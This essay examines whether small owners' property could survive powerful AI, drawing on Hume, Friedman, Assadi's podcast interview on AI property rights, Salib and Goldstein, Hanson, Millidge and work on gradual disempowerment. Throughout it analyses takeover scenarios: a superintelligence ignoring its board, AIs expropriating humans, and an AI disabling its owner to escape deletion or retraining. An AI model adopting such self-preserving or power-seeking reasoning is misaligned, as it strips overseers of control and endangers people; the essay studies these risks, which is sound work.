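G > F + R + P + T

G is what the enforcer gains. F is the cost of the force needed, R is the damage from resistance, P is the production lost, and T is the trust lost among lenders, allies, rivals and others who still matter to the enforcer. All five are measured by what the enforcer cares about, so G is smaller for a ruler who would hate to see people homeless.

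The poorer half of American households own about $4.3 trillion in total, and the United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year. If a government seized all of that wealth and output fell by 14% for one year, the loss would cancel the gain. If everyone stopped working for two months, the loss would exceed the gain. If machines did the work, a stoppage by workers would barely reduce output, and the government could still take the $4.3 trillion.

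The cost of force (F) has often been high because soldiers could leave. In California a soldier earned $7 a month, while by autumn 1848 a miner averaged about $20 a day. The army there shrank from about 1,059 men in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, partly because Mason discharged some at the end of the war and others deserted. The paymaster reported that five warships at Monterey couldn't land a man because anyone who went ashore ran off to the mines. Mason offered $40,000 in rewards for capturing deserters, without success. The government couldn't have collected rent from the miners even if it had wanted to.

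David Hume argued in a 1741 essay that a despot could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but had to persuade his guards that they ought to serve him. With automated enforcement, he would no longer need to persuade the guards. He would instead have to pay to build, power and repair machines, and would run the risk that someone else might take control of them.

Damage from resistance (R) would fall for similar reasons. Strikes would no longer do damage, and a crowd is much less dangerous to machines than to a few frightened police officers. Voters could still remove a government, but only if the machines obeyed the winner. Anyone who controlled something the economy still needed, such as a chip factory, could threaten to destroy it and might keep some bargaining power longer than the retired couple. Without decisive AI, a rival state might also defend the owners.

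If a government took the couple's house today, it would lose no production (P) from them, because they already produce nothing. But it would discourage younger people from working and saving for their own retirement. If hardly anyone could earn a wage, there would be little such work and saving left to discourage. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that people's ability to enforce their rights depends on what they can offer others in exchange for respecting them, and in some cases on force. Most adults can now offer their work.

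Lost trust (T) is the deterrent to expropriation that worthless labor and automated enforcement would weaken least. Powers with strong AI might still need to trade with one another, and Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone then fears being next. AI that gave one power a decisive advantage would remove this deterrent too, since no coalition could punish that power for breaking a promise.

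The gain from taking (G) might also shrink, because small holdings would matter less to an enforcer who was already enormously rich. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, $4.3 trillion would be about half a day's output. Slight goodwill or dislike of trouble might then be enough to make the enforcer leave small owners alone, and supporting everyone would cost little.

But the enforcer would also have less and less to lose by taking property, and an indifferent one would have no reason to be careful. If it wanted the couple's land for a power station, it would gain little by evicting them but lose even less. Greater wealth also doesn't always make an enforcer less interested in what others own. A ruler who already lives as he likes has no use for another house, but an AI whose goal required as much energy and material as possible would always have a use for more.

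### The case against owning galaxies

*On Owning Galaxies* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that today's AI shares would buy nothing, let alone the galaxies that some writers have discussed how to share out, because such an AI would overthrow the system of power behind the shares. In its example, the head of a company has made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself, so he would have no reason to leave if the board invoked its legal right to remove him. An AI that obeyed nobody would have no reason to respect the board's legal rights either.

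The essay also considers a world with many AIs. They might respect one another's property because war would leave them worse off, which is why states often respect international law. But humans would not be parties to these arrangements, and the essay suggests that AIs would be no more likely to honor human contracts than people are to honor the scent marks dogs leave on trees. In the inequality, lost trust would protect only those whose trust an AI needed.

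Talking owners into signing their property away would be even easier for an AI, because it would need no force and would probably meet no resistance. Courts can already set aside some contracts in which one party exploited the other's dependence or confusion, but a judge would have to recognize that this had happened, perhaps while the same AI argued that it had not.

According to the essay, even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. That is bad for large shareholders, but the couple might receive more from such an AI than their fund would ever pay, and the billions of people who own almost nothing could also benefit.

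The argument is persuasive if somebody, or some AI, gains a decisive advantage, but the essay gives little reason to think this will happen. It also moves quickly from what a powerful party could do to what it would do. One commenter imagines a board of directors that controls an obedient superintelligence and must decide who gets to use it. The directors might divide it according to shareholdings, because the law already requires something like that and it would be easy to agree on. The commenter quotes the novelist Tomas Bjartur, who thinks that people who had conspired to seize control would more naturally take equal shares for themselves. The commenter also considers division by shareholdings unlikely, and gives a probability of more than 90% that superintelligence, if it arrives, would not care about property rights.

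### Hume's reply, and its limit

The directors' choice between shareholdings and equal shares would depend on what each expected the others to accept. Hume thought that all property rests on such expectations. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he compared property to two men rowing a boat. They have made no promises, but each pulls his oar because the other does. Similarly, people leave their neighbors' goods alone because they expect the same in return, and everyone is better off. A state still has to deal with thieves, but it needs little force while nearly everyone expects the rules to hold.

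Hume's account also helps with a problem in Hobbes's. The economist David Friedman asks in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), "if civil order is enforced by men with guns, what controls them?" No sovereign is strong enough to force a whole army to obey him. The soldiers obey because each expects the others to, and that expectation is itself a convention.

Friedman describes two farmers of roughly equal strength whose farms are separated by a stream, a boundary both can recognize. If one demands a small tribute, the other can believably refuse, even if a fight would hurt him more than the tribute would, because once he gave way the demands would have no obvious stopping point. Friedman uses the same idea to explain why communist China left Britain in possession of Hong Kong for decades, although it had little legal or moral reason to respect the British claim.

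The miners' protection of sick men's claims is hard to explain by force alone. At Jackass Gulch, once there was enough water to work a claim, a miner who stayed away for five days lost it unless he had a reasonable excuse such as illness. A sick man couldn't have defended his claim, and his neighbors could easily have divided it. But any of them might fall ill the next month and want the same protection.

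A convention could therefore protect small owners for some time after they lost the ability to defend themselves. Machines might enforce existing titles because the people who programmed them took those titles for granted. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* argues that secure property depends fundamentally on keeping the returns to violence low, and a convention helps because a thief can expect others to act against him. Automated enforcement could raise the returns to violence for whoever controlled it.

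One commenter under *On Owning Galaxies* defends the survival of property by citing the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used game theory to explain why animals respect territory. In his model, an owner fights for his territory and a newcomer backs off. Suppose the territory is worth V and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs C. If the newcomer wins with probability q, attacking gives him qV − (1 − q)C on average, while backing off gives him nothing. He does better to attack when

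q > C/(V + C)

If an injury would harm the newcomer three times as much as the territory would benefit him, he should respect the convention unless his chance of winning is above 75%. If he is certain to win, the threat of injury won't deter him, however severe. The commenter replies that other AIs might punish an AI that broke the convention, or that breaking it might weaken the rules the AIs use among themselves. Either could deter the AI, but not if it had a decisive advantage and no equals.

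Hume accepted this consequence of his theory. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist or retaliate. Compassion would require people to treat these creatures gently, he wrote, but justice would not apply to them, and they could own nothing against the will of their masters. Gentle treatment might include a house and an income, but the masters would decide how much to give and when to stop.

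## The view that the powerful will protect property for their own sake

Hume's masters act as one party, so only compassion restrains them. If there were many masters, and each owned things that the others could jointly take, they might have a selfish reason to leave even the helpless alone. Guive Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights* (mentioned in the previous section), applies this idea to AI. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In February 2026, Daniel Filan interviewed him about the essay in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

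### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Assadi puts the value of everything in Alaska, apart from federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Some Americans would object because they care about Alaskans. But Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that every other owner would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so there would also be less for the other states to buy with the wealth they took.

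The seized property would be worth about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. American households own nearly $186 trillion, so if the seizure reduced the value of everyone else's property by just over half a percent, the loss would cancel the gain. Assadi argues that the damage would be far greater, citing evidence including Russia's "war communism" of 1918 to 1921, though a civil war was also wrecking the economy then.

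Filan objected that Alaskans are a poor stand-in for people whose labor is worthless, because Alaskans produce things, own guns, and are in much the same position as other Americans. Seizing the property of people who produce nothing, by contrast, wouldn't discourage production.

Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order from weakest to best. Together they do all the work, while humans live on land and shares. If the AIs took the humans' property because humans were no longer useful, the A systems would have to expect the same treatment once newer systems replaced them. They would then have savings but no way to earn more, as the humans do already, so they should oppose the seizure. An AI doesn't need emotions to reason this way, only a goal that takes resources to pursue. Assadi thinks even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips might prefer working and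 buying paperclips to a risky revolution.

This reasoning applies only to AIs that have something to lose. Assadi argues that AIs without rights would lose little by rebelling, and that their shared grievance would unite them against humans. He would therefore let AIs with consistent, lasting goals refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and own any kind of property, though he doesn't think the AI models of early 2026 had such goals.

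This protection would cost existing owners a lot of money, because people could still own land, chip factories and companies, but not AIs. The retired couple's index fund holds shares in companies that expect to profit from their AIs' work, and those shares would be worth much less if the AIs kept their wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could give companies a fixed part of what their AIs earn.

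Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give away its income could presumably train it to do anything else people wanted, including leaving their property alone. Assadi agreed that property rights would add little safety if such training worked forever. He expects it to work on the first AIs but expects later generations to drift from the values of the first, so property rights would be a safeguard for when training no longer protected people.

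### Peace through trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose similar rights for a different reason. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs and humans will keep the peace if both sides gain more from trading than from fighting.

They start with an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. Under current law the owner may delete or retrain it, and the state will help if it resists. The AI therefore has a reason to disable its owner, and anyone who might help the owner, before they can act. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other, and give these illustrative payoffs:

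| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans are peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better either way, and the same holds for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, but it depends on assumptions, especially that the attacker has an advantage over the defender. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

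Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right raises an AI's payoff from working for an exploitative owner to 1,500, so the AI prefers obedience to a war worth 1,000. But if obedience were worth 900, the AI would fight. Humans would also be constantly tempted to withdraw the right, because every benefit to the AI would come at their expense. Salib and Goldstein don't think a peace treaty would work either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't sue.

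One proposal is to rely on ordinary contracts. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it likes. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, both sides would gain from it, and whichever side started a war would lose all future bargains. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it.

In the table, attacking a peaceful partner brings 2,000 more than leaving it alone. If future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking first. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade would make a stable peace possible without guaranteeing it.

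The difficulty is that humans may have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may remain better than AIs at some tasks for a long time. Even once AIs are better at everything, an AI might pay people to do simple jobs so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research, and a chore would take it one hour but a person ten. The AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below $100 an hour. But if it could run a second copy of itself for $1 an hour, it would pay the person no more than 10 cents an hour.

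People without valuable labor could still offer land or computer chips. But an AI strong enough to win a war could take these, whereas killing a worker would destroy the worker's skill. Trading property therefore protects people less than trading labor does. Assadi's argument is meant for this situation, because it requires AIs to value a property system that includes humans, even if the AIs want nothing that humans sell.

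### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and don't much need the locals to share their opinions. They want affordable goods and neighbors who won't rob them. Hanson concluded that people should worry less about giving robots human values and more about sharing a law with them. If robots used the law that protected human savings to settle their own disputes too, they could not easily discard it.

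The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asked why society doesn't already kill its retirees and take their savings. He answered that organizing the crime would take a lot of effort, and that one success would make the next easier to organize, so everyone would have more to fear afterwards. Retirees also have friends and relatives who would hear about the plan and might propose robbing somebody else. He expected robots to leave humans alone for the same reasons, if they gained power gradually and remained part of human society.

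A reply on LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, partly accepts this but calls retirees weak evidence, because most people are fond of them and their safety may owe more to sympathy than to law. A better test would be groups that many people would gladly rob, such as criminals or hated minorities. Societies have treated some of these groups terribly, though the essay's guess is that most still fared better than they would have without law. Retirees also vote, and nearly everyone expects to retire, whereas no AI expects to become human. The comparison therefore works only if AIs think of humans as one more obsolete group.

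### What the precedent would have to cost

How much fear would it take to stop a selfish actor? Suppose that people without power own 1% of the world's wealth, and that stronger actors could seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. An actor with 10% of all wealth would gain about 0.1% of all wealth, and would then own 10.1%. But the precedent would raise its own chance of losing everything by d. If it faced no other risk, it would compare

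(1 − d) × 10.1 with 10

and should refuse to join if d is more than 0.1/10.1, or about 1 percentage point. An extra risk of 1 in 5,000 each year would add up to that over 50 years. The actor needs no kindness and no trade with the victims, only a small doubt about who would be next.

To deter an actor with wealth w and a possible gain g, the precedent must add more than g/(w + g) to that actor's risk. When the robbers divide everything in proportion to their own wealth, this threshold equals the victims' share of total wealth. If people still owned half of everything, for example, the precedent would have to add more than 50 percentage points to the robbers' risk. On this argument alone, people would be in the most danger while they still owned a large share of wealth, and would become safer as that share shrank. In the early years, though, AIs would presumably also depend more on human labor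 and human-run factories.

The calculation assumes that the actor values wealth in proportion to its size. A cautious actor would refuse at a lower risk, while an impatient one might join at a higher risk because the gains would come now and the loss might not come for decades.

The calculation also assumes that the actor's refusal would prevent the seizure. If the others would go ahead anyway, refusing would leave the actor with the same dangerous precedent and none of the seized property. An actor with a tenth of all wealth might be able to stop the plan, but one with a millionth couldn't. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that small actors might refuse anyway, because anyone who joins a plot risks punishment if it fails, and anyone who hears of a plot has a reason to report it.

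Small or gradual takings are harder to deter. A slightly higher tax on dividends or a new class of shares for insiders wouldn't make a powerful actor expect to lose everything, because governments and companies already do these things. In such cases, d might be close to zero. Assadi agreed that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. His argument is strongest when applied to the sudden seizure of everything humans own.

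### Can the strong draw a line around humans?

The precedent would also stop deterring AIs if they regarded humans as a special case. Filan raised the example of animals. People take animals' land and eat pigs, and hardly anyone refrains for fear that something stronger will one day treat humans the same way. AIs might likewise rob humans without feeling less safe themselves.

Assadi replied that people don't bargain with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, he said, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he borrowed from the researcher Katja Grace. Pigs don't respect anyone's rights either. Until recently, few people had thought about being ruled by something more capable than themselves, but AIs would know from the start that more capable ones were coming.

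Filan suspected that AIs would eventually cooperate in ways humans couldn't follow, just as pigs can't follow company law. Assadi compared this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi thinks the weak can keep the forms of property they understand if they and the strong started out in the same legal system. The example shows that a large difference in sophistication needn't lead to theft, but not that the seller's rights would survive without the human police and judges who now enforce them.

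A clear dividing line makes a seizure easier to organize, as *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains. If everyone can see who belongs to which side, each member of the stronger side can expect the others to join without asking them. The line also gives the robbers an obvious place to stop, so they have less reason to fear a second seizure. In David Friedman's example, two farmers kept the peace because a stream marked where one farm ended. The difference between humans and machines could limit a robbery in the same way.

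The essay recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, so that no single boundary stands out. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly advises making the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable. Assadi expects AIs to join companies and political groups alongside people, and sees no reason for AIs to unite against humans when they could form many other alliances.

He may be right if there are thousands of kinds of AI with different skills and interests. His view would be harder to believe if copies of three or four models did most of the world's work. Those copies might have much more in common with one another than with any person, and they would have little reason to expect that a rule against humans would later apply to them.

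Assadi also considers whether AIs might cooperate so well that they no longer needed property rights. Even rational parties can fail to agree when they hide information from each other or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Some people expect AIs to solve this by reading each other's code, but he notes that neural networks are too opaque for that to be reliable. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He expects these problems to shrink but not disappear. If they did disappear, a united group of AIs would be as dangerous to human owners as a single AI.

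### What if nothing better comes along?

The fear of becoming obsolete depends on further progress. Filan asked what would happen if physical limits made a better AI impossible. Assadi thought this was a long way off. He said fashions and ways of running companies could keep changing even after science was finished, so a system suited to one period might become obsolete in the next. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and live on their savings, but he didn't want his argument to depend on that.

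If AIs knew when progress would end, they could lose their reason to respect property long before then. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob the generation before it. That generation would expect to lose its property however well it behaved, so it would gain nothing by sparing its own predecessors. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, back to the one deciding what to do about humans. If nobody knew when progress would end, each generation would still have some reason to spare its predecessors.

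Filan also asked about AIs that expect to remain the most capable. In his example, the best AIs do 60% of the world's work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. The best AIs have no reason to think they will be robbed next, but Assadi replied that the weaker ones would, and that they might strike or demand higher wages if the best AIs robbed humans. Total household wealth in the United States is about six times annual output. At that ratio, stealing 1% of all wealth would gain the best AIs about three weeks of output, so the robbery would be unprofitable if a strike cost them more than that.

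Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, replacing their victims faster than a human conqueror could. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck their computers first, and that small, cheap models might always suit simple work better than large ones. The best AIs would then only have to build new small models. Filan expected owners to protect valuable computers better in future, and the two agreed that this was an open question. Much therefore depends on whether the weaker AIs would keep some way to inflict losses on the strongest, which humans would already have failed to do.

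### One holder or many

Assadi conceded that his argument fails if one AI, or a closely coordinated group of AIs, becomes able to do everything it needs without help. "It can just expropriate everybody else," he said. He put the risk of extinction or human slavery at about 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single AI rapidly pulling ahead of everyone else.

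These figures are rough guesses, and they don't measure how likely people are to lose their property. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and expects some owners to lose their property as a result. Even in the future he hopes for, people could keep their lives and freedom but lose their houses.

Assadi separately estimates a 5% to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without needing more chips. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1, but that r would be lower if researchers had no new chips or outside data. The evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. If the true chance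 of an intelligence explosion were 50%, human owners would be much less safe, even if the rest of his argument were right.

The argument also applies if humans stay in control and several governments or companies each have powerful AI. None of them would need the couple's labor, but they would own assets in one another's territory and might depend on one another for minerals or chips. A government that confiscated foreigners' shares could expect other governments to do the same to its own investors. Human leaders also have more reason than a top AI to worry that their own property will be taken next, because they grow old and lose power, and then they and their families need the law to protect what they own.

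A joint seizure would be harder to plan if power were split among more holders. Suppose the plotters need more than half of a group of equally strong powers, and each power they approach has a 10% chance of exposing them. With five powers, the one that starts the plot has to approach two others, and the plot has an 81% chance of staying secret. With 101 powers, it has to approach 50, and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

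But having more holders also makes it more likely that one will act recklessly. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, and that others might follow once one had succeeded. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi thought the rest might police such attempts to protect the system, but they could do so only if they noticed in time and were able to stop the attacker. Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that attackers have the advantage.

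Even in a world with many powers, some people might face one alone. If the American government took the couple's house, China would lose nothing and might not object. Other countries have a reason to protect what they own or buy in the United States, but little reason to protect Americans from their own government. The couple's safety would depend on domestic groups that could resist the government and feared being next, as the other states might if Congress turned on Alaska. If one agency controlled all of the country's automated police and soldiers, those groups might be unable to stop the government despite that fear.

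The holder of decisive AI would have nobody to fear, so d in the calculation above would be zero, and any gain would be reason enough to take what others owned. A reader's comment under *Prefer Law to Values* accepts Hanson's case for shared law only if the law can stop anyone from centralizing power. Several roughly equal powers could agree to such a law and enforce it, but once one of them had decisive AI, the others could no longer make it comply.

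## The view that titles could survive and cease to matter

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a May 2024 essay that owners could lose their hold on the economy even if nobody gained decisive AI and nobody broke the law. He was answering people who expect humanity to live as rentiers on the profits of an economy run by AIs. He supposes that humans own all the capital at the start and that the change is peaceful and takes many decades. Even then, he argues, people would probably become much richer but lose control of the economy as their share of the world's wealth shrank toward nothing.

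### How newcomers could gain without taking anything

Millidge starts from the Industrial Revolution. Before it, capital was mostly farmland, and a small class owned most of it. Factories and railways then earned far more than farmland and were much easier to multiply, so industrialists who had started with little overtook the owners of great estates. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power, the AI systems themselves, and others nobody can yet name. The people who own most capital today may therefore not own most of it once these new kinds become valuable.

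People who want to protect themselves by owning a share of every company can't do so through index funds, which leave out private companies, as Trammell and Patel point out. Millidge adds that the fastest-growing firms may not want outside money at all, so outsiders may be unable to buy shares in them. Many early industrialists took a small loan to buy one mill or mine and paid for the next out of its profits.

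Owners of older capital could still charge such firms for land, machines or loans. But to capture the whole gain, they would have to know what each customer could afford. Suppose a farmer can earn £100 a year from a field, before rent. His landlord knows what fields yield and can set the rent close to £100. A mill on the same field might earn £1,000, but the landlord knows nothing about mills, and if he asks too much, the mill owner will rent from a neighbor. The rent might settle at £150, leaving the mill owner £850 a year to invest. Millidge thinks AIs could build their own fortunes this way, because human investors would find the new economy hard to understand and would often ask for too little.

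### What a 1% leak adds up to

Suppose existing owners lose 1% of their share of all wealth to newcomers in each round of growth. After n rounds they hold (0.99)ⁿ of the total, which is about half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Their share shrinks even if their holdings grow, which economists call dilution. Millidge thinks the real loss is much larger than 1%, and guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value created in today's economy.

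He calls a round an "economic generation" and says that faster growth shortens it, but he doesn't give its length. A 1% leak would halve the owners' share within a lifetime if a round lasted a year, but would take about 1,700 years to do so if a round lasted 25 years.

The result also depends on whether the leak applies to everything people own or only to what growth adds. The second version fits a peaceful story better, since newcomers who take nothing from anyone can gain only from new wealth. The table below uses that version. A round is the time total wealth takes to double. People own everything at the start, and newcomers keep a fixed fraction of the return on people's capital. The newcomers' own wealth also doubles each round.

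| Fraction of people's returns that leaks | People's share after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |
| 90% | 0.3% | 2.6 times |

A 1% leak is harmless in this version. People would still own half of everything after the economy had doubled 138 times, which would make it more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, a physically absurd result. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on a large leak, and his figure for the leak in today's economy is a guess. If that figure is right, people could become 58 times richer and still end up with 6% of the total.

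Spending has much the same effect as a leak. If people spend half of their returns while the newcomers reinvest all of theirs, people's share shrinks even if nobody outwits them. Anyone who lives on what they own has to spend some of the return, and the retired couple already sell fund units to pay their bills.

The model also assumes that the newcomers can own what they gain. If they are human founders and managers, humanity's share stays at 100% and only the share of people like the couple falls. Humanity's share falls only if AIs can hold wealth independently, either because the law lets them, as Assadi proposes, or because they run companies that are in practice accountable to no one.

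Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress Assadi used, doubts this would happen. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to a paper with a related argument, he points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs did earn wages, they might have nothing left to save, because people could keep building chips and running more AI copies until an AI's pay barely covered its computing costs. Governments could also tax AI incomes at more than 50% and give the money to people.

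The point about wages is weaker than it looks. Competition also pushes companies' profits toward zero, yet some companies earn far more than their costs for decades because their size or network of users protects them. A few AIs in that position could save and reinvest, and their wealth would compound.

### What happened to Britain's landed families

Millidge's main evidence is the decline of the landed aristocracy, which is best recorded in Britain. In the 1870s about 4,200 landowners held just over half of England and Wales. Peers could block any bill in the House of Lords. W. L. Guttsman, who studied Britain's political elite, counted aristocrats as more than half of all cabinet ministers between 1868 and 1886.

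Most of that influence has gone. In 1911 Parliament ended the Lords' power to block taxes and limited them to delaying most other bills. Between 1916 and 1935 aristocrats made up less than a quarter of cabinet ministers. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Peerage Pressure*, all hereditary peers could sit in the Lords until 1999, when Tony Blair's government severely limited their number. Keir Starmer's government has since set out to remove the rest.

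Their wealth held up much better. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used the probate records of 3,074 hereditary peers, which value what each peer left at death. They found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, and no fall in that wealth when farm prices collapsed in the 1870s, the event historians had blamed for the aristocracy's decline. Wealth began to decline with the peers who inherited their titles shortly after the First World War.

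In The Conversation, the same researchers estimate that the average peer's wealth, in today's money, was over £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Even at the low point, the average peer was among the richest 1% of the population.

Probate records leave out wealth held in trusts, which many peers used to avoid tax, so the real decline was probably smaller than these averages show. But the averages also include businessmen who had only recently received titles. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that these richer newcomers hid a decline between the wars. It dates the serious decline to the Second World War, later than the 2024 paper does. It also found that peers' wealth has returned to Victorian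 levels in real terms but not relative to the rest of the economy.

Millidge is therefore right that a class can stay rich while it loses most of its power, but his explanation fits the peers less well. Voters and taxes seem to have hurt them more than industrialists did. The peers lost their veto before they lost their money, and *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes much of their political decline to new parties and limits on the House of Lords. When their wealth did fall, so did that of other rich people. The richest 1% owned about 70% of British wealth around 1900 and less than 20% by the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and later reached 80%.

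The peers' record also suggests that owners can move their wealth into new forms of capital. According to the historian F. M. L. Thompson, land yielded about 3% a year in the 1920s, while securities yielded 7% to 8%. A landowner who sold a £100,000 estate and bought securities could more than double his income, from £3,000 to at least £7,000. But he gave up his tenants, and with them much of his standing in the county. Historians also link the loss of land to the loss of safe parliamentary seats, where people who depended on the landowner had voted for his candidate.

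Many families kept all or part of their land. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. They still collect rent from that land, but owning it no longer gives them a veto over legislation.

An aristocrat's son could become a banker or marry an industrialist's daughter, so many families joined the class that was replacing them. Owners facing AI won't have that option unless people can somehow merge with AIs, which Millidge hopes will eventually be possible.

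### Owners who don't control their companies

Owners can also lose control of an asset while their share of it stays the same. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, described how this had happened to American shareholders. By their count, managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies, because the shares were spread among so many people that none held enough to challenge the managers.

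Small shareholders have little reason to monitor managers. If $5,000 of the couple's fund is invested in a company and its managers waste 1% of its value, the couple lose $50. The time they would spend reading the accounts is worth more than that, and they couldn't dismiss the managers anyway. Millidge expects the problem to get worse when AIs run companies, because the AIs would be faster and much better informed than investors and would work in industries that few people understood. He thinks people could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

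AI could also help the owners. Davidson expects superhuman AI to invest on people's behalf, and the same systems could supervise managers. If an AI adviser could read all of a company's contracts for a few cents per shareholder, it would be worth using even to protect $50. A fund could buy one very good adviser and divide the cost among millions of savers.

The owners would still have to trust the adviser. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. Two auditors who each miss 10% of frauds will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones.

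A good adviser also can't give its client more votes, and ordinary investors have little voting power at several leading AI companies. According to company filings, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13% of Meta's shares in 2024 but about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, which has also issued a class of shares with no votes. Even a well-informed index fund could lose every vote at these companies that the founders opposed.

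OpenAI and Anthropic separate income from control in another way, to keep investors from overriding the companies' stated missions. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the whole board. Anthropic announced in 2023 that trustees with no financial stake in the company would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. These rules may protect the public from shareholders who care only about profit, but they also mean that someone could own a large part of the AI economy and have little say in what it does.

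### When institutions stop needing people

Citizens could lose influence over their governments much as shareholders lose control of companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to cooperate. They suggest that the second reason's importance is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen the need for people disappear.

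Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labor. Farmers and shippers supply coffee because workers can pay for it. If wages disappeared and AIs controlled more of the spending, firms would produce more of what AIs used, such as computing equipment, and less of what people wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI replaces people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, the state will have less reason to educate them and listen to them. Elections might continue, but elected politicians would decide less and less, because they could rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

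Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AIs could create and spread beliefs among themselves, a harmful belief could survive without human followers. The paper also compares a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

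According to Kulveit and colleagues, fixing one of these systems can weaken people's influence over another. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The couple would in effect trade their fund for a larger public pension, which Congress can cut.

In notes he describes as "very rough", Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If AI did what they wanted, it could warn them that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. He guesses that AI is about ten times as likely to cause an extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals, as it is to leave all humans powerless while working as intended.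 Even if he is right, the couple would be no better off, because they aren't among the few dozen.

Formal authority also doesn't guarantee power. The British tax office still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends it. But it took open conflict to strip British monarchs of their power. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and the country later drove out James II.

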